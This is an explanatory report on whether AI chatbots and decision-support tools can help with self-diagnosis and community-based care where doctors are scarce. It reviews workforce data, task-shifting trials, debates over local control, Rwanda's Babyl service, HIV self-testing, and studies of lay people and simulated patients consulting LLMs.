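# AI for self-diagnosis and community-based care in under-served regions

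## Who lacks care, and who provides it where doctors are few?

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools for health care include chatbots that answer questions about symptoms, software that advises health workers during consultations, and programs that read X-rays and laboratory tests. Supporters propose them for places with few doctors, where the tools might help people self-diagnose (work out their own likely condition without a health professional) and might let local health workers do more of what doctors do elsewhere.

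An under-served region is one where people cannot readily get adequate care because of distance, cost, staff shortages or exclusion. Examples include a hill district a day's walk from the nearest hospital and a poor suburb of a rich city where no doctor is taking new patients. Most of the research on AI for such places comes from Africa and Asia.

### Where doctors are missing

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, or one for about 3,300 people, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), who ran a trial of AI advice in Kenyan clinics. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged 3.9 per 1,000 in 2023, or one for about 256 people, up from 3.3 per 1,000 ten years earlier, according to the OECD's *Doctors (overall number and distribution)*.

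Doctors are only part of the shortage. The African region has 46% of the health workers of all kinds that it needs, according to *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026), a summary of a World Health Organization (WHO) report. The workforce grew from 4.3 million in 2018 to 5.72 million in 2024, but need grew too, and WHO still projects a shortage of 5.85 million in 2030. WHO's *Key publications* page gives a projected global shortage of 11 million by 2030. In *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*, Knight, Bienhoff and colleagues (2026) estimated much larger shortages by measuring the 2023 workforce against a fixed standard, a score of 80 out of 100 on an index of how well health services cover people's needs. Reaching that score would take 7.1 million more doctors and 23.9 million more nurses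 and midwives. South Asia has the largest gaps in absolute terms, according to ReachMD's account of the study.

In 2024 about 943,000 trained health workers in the African region had no job, while clinics were short of staff. For every ten doctors and nurses working in the region, at least one works abroad, according to Ghana News Agency's *Africa's Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026). Part of the shortage is therefore due to a lack of money for salaries. WHO estimates that closing the gap would cost roughly four US dollars more per person per year. African governments have since adopted an agenda, announced by WHO, to train and retain 3 million more health workers by 2035. AI software may help a clinic's existing staff do more, but it doesn't give health ministries the money to hire more nurses, and donors are cutting health aid.

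Rich countries have under-served regions too. Across 18 OECD countries in 2023, metropolitan areas had 5.0 doctors per 1,000 people and remote areas had 3.2, according to the OECD's *Physical access to services*. Lithuania had 6.6 in its metropolitan areas and two in its remote ones, while Japan and Korea spread their doctors fairly evenly. On average, 17% of rural people live more than 45 minutes' drive from a hospital, and in Norway the share is 43%. Doctors tend to avoid such places because they worry about their careers and about life outside work. *Geographic Imbalances in Doctor Supply and Policy Responses*, an OECD working paper, adds that poor urban and suburban areas in some countries also have trouble attracting doctors. Still, a remote area with the OECD average of 3.2 doctors per 1,000 has about ten times the density of sub-Saharan Africa, and usually has an ambulance service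 and a working telephone line to a specialist, so a tool that helps in one setting may add little in the other.

### Who treats people instead

The worker nearest to patients is often a community health worker, a local person with brief training who gives basic care and advice in homes and villages. Knight and colleagues estimated that the world had 7.6 million of them in 2023, about one for every two doctors, and that nine in ten were women. Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest density of every type of health worker the researchers counted except community health workers.

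Rwanda relies heavily on its 58,000 community health workers, who work in teams of four that each look after about 60 households, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report. In Mwulire, a rural sector in the east, the health ministry credited them with up to 65% of malaria screening and up to 82% of malaria treatment over six months. They are the main providers of care there for malaria, a common disease with a simple test and a standard drug.

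Patients who reach a clinic may see a nurse or a clinical officer, a mid-level practitioner who treats patients where doctors are scarce. In Kenya, clinical officers train for three years and diagnose, prescribe and refer across all of primary care. Agweyu and colleagues note that clinical officers often have no one more senior to consult about a hard case.

Many people first go to a pharmacist, or to a shopkeeper or market trader with no training in medicines, who may sell them a few tablets based on a description of the problem. Relatives provide much of the remaining care. For example, a mother decides whether a child's fever can wait until morning, and a daughter keeps track of her father's blood pressure pills. WHO defines health workers as people whose main activity is improving health, so its totals leave out these traders and relatives, although its recent policy work does include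 unpaid carers. They matter here because they can use a chatbot on an ordinary phone but not software inside a clinic's record system.

### What task-shifting had achieved before AI

Health planners use "task-shifting" to mean moving a medical task from more specialised staff to less specialised staff, or to patients. Fulton, Scheffler and colleagues (2011), in *Health workforce skill mix and task shifting in low income countries*, stressed that the people who take over the task have less training or training tailored narrowly to it. Coales, Jennings and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of health workers engaging in task shifting to deliver health care*, pointed out that the specialist may remain involved as a supervisor.

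*Investigating Software Requirements for Systems Supporting Task-Shifted Interventions* traces organised task-shifting programmes back to China in the 1950s and Thailand in the 1970s, and cites a survey of 39 mostly rich countries in which 27 had moved tasks from physicians to nurses. HIV made task-shifting urgent in Africa, because millions of people needed lifelong drugs and standard treatment required a doctor and a hospital. *Potential impact of task-shifting on costs of antiretroviral therapy and physician supply* (2009) describes two of the early randomised trials. In South Africa, nurses who monitored patients on HIV drugs did no worse than doctors. In Uganda, lay workers delivered the drugs to patients' homes and checked on them there, with a full evaluation every six months. These patients had about the same death rate and control of the virus as patients who travelled to a clinic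 every month. By 2010, the literature had grown enough for *A systematic review of task-shifting for HIV treatment and care in Africa* (Callaghan, Ford and Schneider) to include 84 studies.

The widest recent survey, *Task-sharing for non-communicable disease prevention and control* (Tesema, Mabunda and colleagues, 2025), gathered 149 randomised trials on chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression from 31 low- and middle-income countries. Most of the trials used nurses or community health workers. In 120 trials, or 81%, at least one main result favoured task-shifting. Nineteen found no difference, one found harm or a worse result, and the rest were mixed. In a Zimbabwean trial, community health workers taught structured problem-solving to people with common mental disorders, and the patients' average symptom score was 3.8 at the end, compared with 8.9 in the comparison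 group. Task-shifting also seems to save money. *Does task shifting yield cost savings and improve efficiency for health systems?* (Seidman and Atun, 2017) found substantial evidence of savings across 34 studies.

The 81% figure somewhat overstates how well the practice works, because a trial with several main results counted as positive if just one was good, and the reviewers kept trials with a high risk of bias. Only about a quarter of the trials took place in purely rural areas.

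Two blood pressure trials suggest that health workers who are not physicians achieve more when they can treat patients themselves. In rural China, such workers could start treatment, adjust doses and hand out free or discounted drugs. Among nearly 34,000 people, heart attacks, strokes and other serious heart events fell by about a third, from 2.4% of patients a year to 1.6%. In rural South Africa, lay workers booked appointments, filed records, took measurements and gave advice, but left diagnosis and prescribing to nurses. Blood pressure control did not improve. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Tesema and colleagues' recommendations of better training, enough resources and a formal place in the health system. These workers also need supervision, as in Uganda, where the clinic still examined every patient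 twice a year.

In some African countries, up to half of the health workers whom officials class as employed are unpaid volunteers, Ghana News Agency reported. A new task or app adds to the work of these volunteers, who are free to quit.

Most of these programmes also kept the task narrow. Only 17 of the 149 trials covered two or more conditions, and many of them enrolled patients who already had a diagnosis. A worker who must assess anyone who comes in, whether with a cough, a headache or belly pain, has a harder job. Older task-shifting programmes handled this with flow charts and referral. AI developers now offer advice on nearly any complaint, and the trials above cannot show whether that works.

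### Reaching care and getting good care

People need good care as well as access to a health worker. India's Janani Suraksha Yojana programme pays women to give birth in health facilities. Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) report in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* that more than 50 million women did so, yet survival of mothers and newborns did not improve. Many of the births took place in primary care centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications.

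Kruk and colleagues estimated that 8.6 million people in low- and middle-income countries died in 2016 of conditions they would have survived with good care. Of these, 3.6 million had not used health care, and 5.0 million had used it but received poor care. The second group made up 58% of the deaths, which later authors usually round to 60%. *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era*, the 2018 report of a *Lancet Global Health* commission, concluded that poor quality had become a bigger barrier to reducing deaths than lack of access.

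The figure comes from a model, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that 1,000 people catch pneumonia and 100 die, but only 20 would have died in a country with a strong health system. Good care could then have prevented 80 deaths. Suppose also that 700 of the 1,000 sought care, and that people who stay at home die at a rate of 15%. If all 700 had received good care, 14 of them would have died, along with 45 of the 300 at home, for a total of 59 deaths instead of 100. The model attributes the difference of 41 deaths to poor-quality care, and the other 39 preventable deaths to people not using care.

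Kruk and colleagues inferred the death rate among people who stayed at home, which nobody had observed, from countries in the same region with high death rates. If the rate in the example is 12% instead of 15%, the split changes from 41 and 39 to 50 and 30. The researchers also defined using care broadly. For diabetes, one visit to a health facility in the past year was enough, and if a patient later dropped out of treatment, they held the health system responsible. The 60% is therefore a rough number, which is good evidence that both problems are large but weak evidence about which is larger in any one district.

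It also combines everything that can go wrong after a patient arrives, from a missed diagnosis to a shortage of drugs. A separate WHO estimate gives some idea of the mix in Africa. Health workers there correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in only 40% of those. Out of 100 patients, 38 leave with the wrong diagnosis, 37 with the right diagnosis but the wrong treatment, and 25 with both right. A tool that only perfected diagnosis would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

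### Terms used in the research

Software meant to improve the quality of care is usually decision support, which advises a health worker on diagnosis, treatment or referral and leaves the decision to the worker. Older versions follow fixed rules. For example, if a child has a cough and breathes faster than a set rate, the program suggests pneumonia. Agweyu and colleagues write that such programs can bring care closer to guidelines, but that rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with daily work have limited their effect.

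Newer versions use a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, then train it further to answer questions in ordinary language. It can work from a health worker's free-text notes or a patient's own account, without a form. It can also produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Because most of the medical text it learns from comes from rich countries, it may recommend a scan that the nearest hospital does not offer, or give too little weight to malaria.

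Researchers often test these systems on vignettes, short written cases that stand in for real patients. A vignette might describe a two-year-old with three days of fever and fast breathing, and ask for the likely diagnosis and the next step. Vignettes are cheap, they put nobody at risk, and every person or model can be given the same set. But whoever wrote the case has already done part of the diagnosis by noticing the fast breathing and deciding to mention it, while a frightened parent may not notice it or think to mention it.

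Studies with real patients may measure the process of care, health outcomes or both. A process measure describes how a health worker gave care, such as whether the notes were complete or the prescription followed the guideline. A health outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. The Kenyan trial measured both. Physicians graded the clinical officers' notes, and researchers telephoned patients over the following two weeks to learn whether treatment had failed. Researchers often use process measures because they change quickly, whereas deaths and hospital admissions are so rare in primary care that a trial needs a great many patients to detect a difference. Better notes and closer adherence to guidelines should lead to healthier patients, but they may not if the drug is out of stock, the patient cannot afford it or the illness would have passed anyway.

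## Why might AI give communities more control over their care?

Supporters often say that AI will "democratise" health care, and their argument starts from the shortage of trained people. Training a doctor takes years, whereas a program that gives medical advice can run on every phone in a district at little extra cost. AI might also extend task-shifting to many more conditions by giving health workers instructions for each. If patients could deal with minor problems at home, clinic staff would have more time for the seriously ill.

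At its strongest, the argument is a chain of five claims that researchers can test separately:

1. AI makes medical knowledge cheap and available locally.
2. Patients and local health workers can turn that knowledge into better decisions.
3. The care they then need is within reach.
4. The people who need the tools most can use them.
5. Control and money stay local.

The argument that AI gives communities more control over their care can fail at several points. Suppose a mother in a hill village asks a chatbot about her two-year-old, who has a fever and is breathing fast. If the chatbot handles her language badly or names the wrong illness, she may be worse off than if she had asked nobody. If she forgets to mention the fast breathing, or distrusts the advice and waits until morning, the chatbot's knowledge hasn't improved her decision. If she follows good advice and walks for a day to a clinic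 that has run out of antibiotics, her child is no better. If only her richer neighbours have phones, only their children benefit. If everything works but a distant company owns the chatbot, her child recovers, but the village now depends on a supplier that can raise its prices or leave.

Losses at each step compound. If 60 of 100 sick people can use the tool, the advice is right for 90% of them, 70% of those act on it, and half of those find the drug in stock, then about 19 of the 100 get the right treatment. Some of the 19 would have got it without the tool. A more accurate model can raise only the 90% figure.

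Local ownership does not guarantee that an AI tool gives good health advice, and a tool owned by a foreign company can still save lives.

### Three meanings of "democratise"

People use "democratise" to mean at least three things. One is wider access, so that more people can get advice or treatment. Another is more say for patients, who might choose to test themselves at home or question a diagnosis they now understand. The most demanding is community control, in which the people who use a service can decide what it covers, change it and keep it running, perhaps through a local council or clinic committee.

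Rwanda's Babyl service gave many people access to care without giving communities control over it. Babyl, the local arm of the British company Babylon Health, used a chatbot to assess symptoms, recommend treatment and book remote appointments with doctors. Furere, Absolomon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, report that Babyl reached 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health facilities and had enrolled 2 million people by August 2020, about half of whom had used it to seek care. Rural patients told the researchers that they saved two to three US dollars for each trip they avoided. Many women valued the privacy, so Babyl also gave some patients more say in their care.

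Babylon struggled for months to raise money, and two of its American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in August 2023. Early that month, Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl, Babylon's Rwandan service, to draw up a contingency plan, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). Babyl stopped operating that September, despite a ten-year agreement with the government. In *Babyl Paradox*, Vota (2025) blames foreign ownership. He cites research in which people posing as patients with malaria or respiratory infections got better care from Babyl than from clinics, but the quality of its care did not save the service.

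Furere and colleagues instead say that Babyl was halted for redesign because of several problems, including reliance on donors and poor links with clinics. They finished their interviews in January 2023, seven months before the bankruptcy, so the interviews are better evidence of why patients gave up on Babyl than of why it closed. Clinics often lacked the medicines that Babyl's doctors prescribed. Everyone over 50 in the study needed an agent's help to register, and five of the 12 health centres had no agent. The researchers chose participants to cover a range of experiences, so these proportions may not hold for Rwanda as a whole.

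### Who makes the case

Yogan Pillay and Neli Mokhunoane, who work on HIV and tuberculosis at the Gates Foundation, propose "digital self-care" for South Africa in Daily Maverick's *Primary healthcare of the future*. They were responding to the cuts in American health aid that began in January 2025. Their main aim is to give people reliable information and more control over their health, and a secondary aim is to take pressure off clinics. The service would reach people in shops, markets, transport hubs and the queues for social grants. Its priorities are HIV self-tests that automatically link people to treatment, chatbots for drug refills and side effects, home checks of blood pressure and blood sugar with rules for when to seek help, and follow-up on contraception.

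These are narrow tasks, and many of the patients would already have a diagnosis, so the proposal is closer to the task-shifting that has worked in trials than to a chatbot for any complaint. Pillay and Mokhunoane also want tools to be designed with the people who will use them (codesign) and to follow open technical standards, so that a health department can change suppliers. Patients could report long waits and missing drugs, which would put pressure on clinic managers and give communities a say in the service, but not the power to run it.

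The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, speaks of self-reliance. In the interview *Africa-Led AI Crucial for Self-Reliant Healthcare* (2025), Landry Dongmo Tsague, who directs its primary care centre, said this means that African countries should take primary responsibility for their health systems while still working with partners. He wants developers to train algorithms on African data, and he wants the data to stay in Africa. He also said that AI will not help a clinic that has no electricity or water.

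African leaders took up the same theme at a conference in Addis Ababa in November 2026, but they talked mostly about making medicines and vaccines at home and paying for health care from their own budgets, according to Xinhua's *African leaders calls for greater health sovereignty* (2026). Ethiopia, which leads the African Union's work on AI and digital health, presented its plans there. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that technology should let midwives far from any hospital ask specialists for help with difficult births, according to allAfrica's *Cphia 2026 Opens With Focus On Health Sovereignty and Action* (2026). These leaders mainly want control for governments and continental bodies, and a government could own every server without giving villagers any way to change the service.

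Elaine Nsoesie, a global health researcher at Boston University, writes in Think Global Health's *Using AI to Decolonize Health Care in Africa* that more than 70% of global health leaders come from high-income countries and that major funders give most of their grants to institutions there. She thinks AI can help to "decolonise" the field if Africans lead the projects and involve the community from start to finish. Decolonising here means moving power and ownership to the people whom the health problems affect.

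Nsoesie's examples include AirQo, an air-quality system built by researchers at Makerere University in Uganda. They fitted monitors to motorcycle taxis, held sessions in local languages and recruited mechanics as ambassadors for cleaner air. The system has since spread to eight African cities outside Uganda. It shows that African institutions can build and run such technology, but measuring air pollution is a very different task from diagnosing a patient. Nsoesie accepts that AI will not fix the unjust distribution of money and power. She asks funders to pay for computing facilities inside African institutions, because developers there will otherwise always depend on companies elsewhere.

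Bill Gates's argument is mainly about access. In a speech in Kigali, *Paul E. Farmer Butaro Dialogues on Health Equity and Innovation* (Gates, 2026), he said that if AI takes its normal course, it will go to rich countries, because their customers can pay and they have the data centres. He called that a great injustice and said that people in need should get AI "right at the beginning", since Africa has the world's most overloaded health workers. Jerving (2026) reported in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* that in January 2026 Gates and Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, which finances HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, said that poorer countries might overtake richer ones in using AI for health. Gates's foundation is paying for part of this through OpenAI's *Horizon 1000*, a joint programme for African clinics.

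Gates's point about markets is plausible, since HIV drugs reached Africa years after they reached rich countries. But the case for early delivery supports wider access and doesn't address who will own the tools. Gates also said developers still had to check whether the tools work in local languages and cover the health conditions that matter most locally.

### Why critics expect inequality to persist

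Sekalala and Chatikobo (2024), in *Colonialism in the new digital health agenda*, reply that digital tools can entrench inequality even as more people gain access to them. In their account, clinics and apps in poorer countries produce health records, which companies and foundations, mostly in rich countries, collect and treat as a private asset. The companies use the data to develop products, and intellectual property law lets them charge for those products. A start-up in Nairobi or Kampala must then pay for AI models, cloud storage and a place in the app stores, while larger firms hire away its engineers. On this view, each new user adds to the owners' advantage, so wider access can increase the imbalance of power.

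Sekalala and Chatikobo also worry that governments may feel less obliged to build and staff clinics if they believe an app is a cheap and quick route to health care. The app would help some people, but those who cannot use it would wait longer for a clinic. Sekalala and Chatikobo therefore want health officials to ask whether a problem needs an app at all, and call for strong regulation shared between countries and for collective ownership of health data.

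Sekalala and Chatikobo's article is theoretical and has no data of its own, so it identifies a danger without showing how often it occurs. Babyl fits part of their account, since its active users in Furere and colleagues' study were mostly urban and educated, and the service ended soon after its foreign parent failed. Nsoesie would agree with much of their analysis, but she wants Africans to build their own AI now, whereas Sekalala and Chatikobo put more weight on regulation and doubt that developers can avoid relying on the large firms' infrastructure.

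Sekalala and Chatikobo also object to the emphasis on individual choice, drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that stresses the ties between a person and the community. With an app, one person opts in or out, but in some African settings people make decisions about health together with their community. "Democratise" can therefore mean giving control to individuals or to communities, and the two can conflict. For example, a woman who wants to learn her HIV status without telling her husband needs privacy from the people who would share in a community decision.

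### HIV self-testing as a precedent

People were taking over parts of their own care before AI chatbots existed. WHO's *Self-care for health and well-being* (2026) defines self-care as the ability of individuals, families and communities to look after their health and cope with illness, with or without a health worker. WHO's guideline on self-care (2022) describes self-care tools as a push towards greater autonomy within a safe and supportive environment. WHO stresses that self-care complements the health system and does not replace it.

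HIV self-testing is a useful precedent because it is a form of self-diagnosis that has already spread across Africa. A person takes a sample of blood or oral fluid, runs a rapid test and reads the result in private. Anyone who tests positive then sees a health worker for a confirmatory test before starting lifelong treatment. In July 2015, only two countries had a national self-testing policy and were implementing it, according to *The Self‐Testing AfRica (STAR) Initiative*, an account of the project that did most to introduce self-testing. WHO (2025) reported that 109 countries had policies supporting it by January 2025.

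The test was simple, but making it widely available took a great deal of organisation. STAR's researchers tried distributing kits through clinics, workplaces, partners and community outreach, while others on the project worked with regulators and gave manufacturers demand forecasts. WHO recommended self-testing in 2016. The price of a kit fell from between $3.50 and $16 in 2015 to $1 in 2022, after two organisations guaranteed manufacturers a minimum volume of sales (Granich, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *HIV self-testing and the global diagnostic gap*). Treatment was also available, and in Zambia in 2016, 87% of people who knew they had HIV were taking it.

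*Scaling Up HIV Self-Testing in Africa* (Allorant, Bekelynck and colleagues, 2026) uses government records from eight countries. Self-test kits made up 63% of all HIV tests in Lesotho but under 1% in Kenya. The records count every kit that health workers handed out, used or not, and Lesotho's share is high partly because testing in clinics collapsed. New diagnoses and the number of people starting treatment stayed stable in most of the countries. In a separate analysis of five countries, self-testing produced between 0.6 and 6 extra diagnoses per 100 kits, but it significantly increased the number of people starting treatment only in Kenya (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). A diagnosis at home did not reliably lead to treatment, even with a good test and an effective drug.

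A chatbot has a harder task than an HIV test, which checks for one infection and has the same next step after every positive result. When a parent asks about a feverish child, the child might need any of a dozen next steps, or none, and the clinic may have no test to confirm what the chatbot suggested.

Self-testing also gave patients more say without giving communities much control. In 2020, three foreign or international funders bought 86% of the kits on record. Buyers obtained about 6.5 million kits that year, against an estimated need of 177 million in low- and middle-income countries. Granich and colleagues blame the slow rollout on cautious purchasing, repeated pilot projects and routine supervision by health workers, which took away the privacy that made self-testing attractive. They believe the delay led to many deaths, though nobody has modelled how many. They want countries and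 communities to decide how many kits to buy and how to distribute them.

Their complaint about supervision seems to conflict with the experience of Babyl, where older patients could not register without an agent. But a test with one result is much easier to use alone than a service that requires an insurance check, a phone code and a profile. In Eswatini, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) makes help optional. People can test at home and turn to a counsellor, in person or by hotline, if the result is positive. MSF says that self-care should never be a second-best for people the health system excludes.

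## Can people diagnose themselves with an AI chatbot?

Self-diagnosis with a chatbot has four steps. The user describes the symptoms. The chatbot asks for more detail, or fills the gaps with assumptions. It then suggests what the illness might be and how urgent it is. Finally, the user decides what to believe and what to do.

That last decision is a form of self-triage, which means deciding how urgently one needs care and where to seek it. A mother who mistakes her child's pneumonia for malaria may still correctly decide to leave for the clinic that night. Researchers therefore usually score diagnosis and urgency separately.

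People looked up their symptoms online long before chatbots existed. Search results are often fragmented and can list severe or unlikely illnesses first, which makes some people more anxious. A chatbot can combine the information into one answer, respond to follow-up questions and fit its explanation to the details a user gives, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. One might reasonably expect chatbot users to do better than people using a search engine.

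### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can diagnose themselves with an AI chatbot. The study took place at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten cases and imagined having the symptoms at home. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. Participants then said which health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the cases and agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

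The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs or to a control group. The models were GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had at the time; Llama 3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run); and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

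When the researchers gave the models the full text of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models named one in about 69% of cases, and the participants then named one in fewer than 34.5%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that doctors call red flags.

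When tested without users, the models chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases. The best group of chatbot users was right in 44.2% of cases, which was not statistically different from the control group. Across all four groups, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% expected from random guessing. Participants with and without a chatbot tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The scoring was strict, since an answer one level off counted as wrong. But the result still matters for remote areas, because even a user who gave the model every detail and followed its advice exactly would have chosen the wrong level of care almost half the time.

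Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment than chatbots. Their data support this for identifying the illness, but chatbots made no measurable difference to how well people decided where to go for care.

### Where the information got lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Doctors interview their patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and these models did not question users enough. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could say.

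How people word a message to a chatbot can matter as much as the facts they include. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* gives the example of two people on the same drug. One calls it a morning pill for the nerves, and the other gives its name, the dose and the diagnosis. The paper cites earlier research which found that models' clinical answers change with the style of a message, and that the differences are concentrated in vulnerable groups. Someone with little schooling or writing in a second language may therefore get worse advice for the same symptoms.

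Models also made poor assumptions. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on one term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another model gave a participant in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

The advice was inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, which can kill within hours. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In two more conversations, the model's first suggestion was correct, but it added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

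The largest loss of correct answers came at the end, when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users wrote down 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. Even choosing at random would have lost some correct answers, since users wrote down fewer conditions than the models mentioned. But people who could tell good suggestions from bad ones would have raised the share of right answers well above 34%, and these users barely raised it. One participant trusted the advice because the AI "seemed pretty confident", while others noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

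### Why earlier tests missed the problem

Developers often test medical LLMs on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave their three models 236 exam questions on the same conditions as the vignettes. For every combination of model and vignette, the model's exam score was higher than the percentage of its users who named a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored over 80% while under 20% of its users named a relevant condition.

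The researchers also replaced the human participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their success on a given vignette did not predict how well real people would do on it. A simulated patient reads the whole case and reports it in order, which avoids much of what makes self-diagnosis hard.

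*Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. One part of the software picks the flowchart that fits the complaint, another works out which branch the user's answer leads to, and a third writes the replies. The right flowchart was among the top three choices 95.29% of the time, and the software followed the branches correctly 99.10% of the time. All of the conversations were simulated, which is a reason to be careful with these results.

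The idea behind it is still sensible, since with a fixed set of questions users don't have to guess what to mention. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* offers some support from newer models. The researchers gave the models clinical data on people with low back pain, first the main complaint alone and then the answers to a structured questionnaire. The questionnaire generally improved the diagnoses. It also improved triage, though the gain was statistically significant only for ChatGPT 5.1. The clinic was simulated, so the study doesn't show how well patients at home would answer the questions or use the advice.

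### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound. More medical knowledge could not have helped the models name conditions much better, because the old models already got 95% right when they had the whole case. A newer model would have to help by asking better questions, giving consistent answers and making clear which of its suggestions to act on. It could also become much better at judging urgency.

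A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, tested later models with 6,360 adults. Each adult read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three possible causes and chose between immediate care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week and managing at home. They then consulted either a DeepSeek model (V3 or R1) or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the vignettes to four models on their own and to 33 experienced physicians. Because the adults answered twice, the trial can show how often they corrected a wrong answer after using a tool and how often they abandoned a right one. The trial ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025, but its registry entry describes the design without reporting results.

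When results appear, they will need careful reading. The participants came from an online survey platform and had good records there, so they were probably more comfortable with screens and text than most villagers. The researchers excluded people who answered "don't know", which removed some of the people the chatbot failed to help. They also excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek or under three minutes with a search engine. The higher limit may have removed more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group.

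Other researchers are trying to improve how people and chatbots communicate. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* compares a standard chatbot with a structured one designed to draw out more symptoms and make the advice easier to interpret. The study was recruiting participants in mid-2026. Capital Medical University's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* will test whether a three-minute lesson helps people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI.

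People with some medical training seem to gain a lot from using an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases. Those with an LLM put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. This may be because the students knew what to tell the model and how to judge its answers, but the cases were also unusual. One was a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which no student recognised unaided and 85.3% recognised with an LLM. The Oxford vignettes described common conditions that many people can recognise on their own, so a chatbot had less to add. Because the two studies differ in both users and cases, we can't tell from them which difference matters more.

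The Oxford cases were also imaginary. Real patients can answer questions that no vignette covers, such as whether the pain gets worse on the stairs, and they have a stronger reason to get the answer right than a participant paid £2.25. They may also be frightened, feverish or in a hurry. The Oxford data don't show which of these effects is larger.

### Trained actors as patients in China

Researchers can also test a chatbot by training healthy people to consult it as patients. Si, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, did this with ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot made by Baidu. The actors followed scripts for asthma and for unstable angina, a type of chest pain that can come before a heart attack. They played 64 patient profiles, which varied by age, sex, wealth, insurance, place of residence and household registration.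 Each profile was used three times for each illness, making 384 consultations between December 2023 and April 2024.

ERNIE Bot gave a correct diagnosis in 77.3% of the consultations and recommended at least one suitable medicine in 94.3%. But it requested unnecessary tests in 91.9% and recommended unnecessary or unsuitable medicines in 57.8%. On average it suggested about three tests and four medicines. A family that pays for its own care could spend more on these than on the doctor's visit the chatbot was meant to replace.

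The study counted a diagnosis as correct if any of ERNIE Bot's suggestions was right. If only the first suggestion counts, accuracy falls to 55.5%. The chatbot also covered only about a fifth of the questions and tests that guidelines treat as essential, and about a twentieth for asthma. It mostly recognised a typical pattern in what the actor told it. That can work well for a textbook case of asthma but fail for a patient who has a different condition with similar symptoms, and the study included no such patients.

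Wealthier patients got more of everything, including an average of 4.45 medicines, compared with 3.73 for poorer patients. Since the symptoms were the same, the extra medicines probably didn't help. Living in a rural area made no difference to the results.

In February 2025 the researchers had actors present the same two illnesses to primary care providers in Luohe, a city in Henan province, and to two newer chatbots. Each had 40 consultations. The table compares the results with those for ERNIE Bot.

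| Results from Si and colleagues | Correct diagnosis | At least one suitable medicine | Any unnecessary test | Any unsuitable medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care providers, Luohe | 25.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 | 77.3% | 94.3% | 91.9% | 57.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 92.5% | 100% | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |

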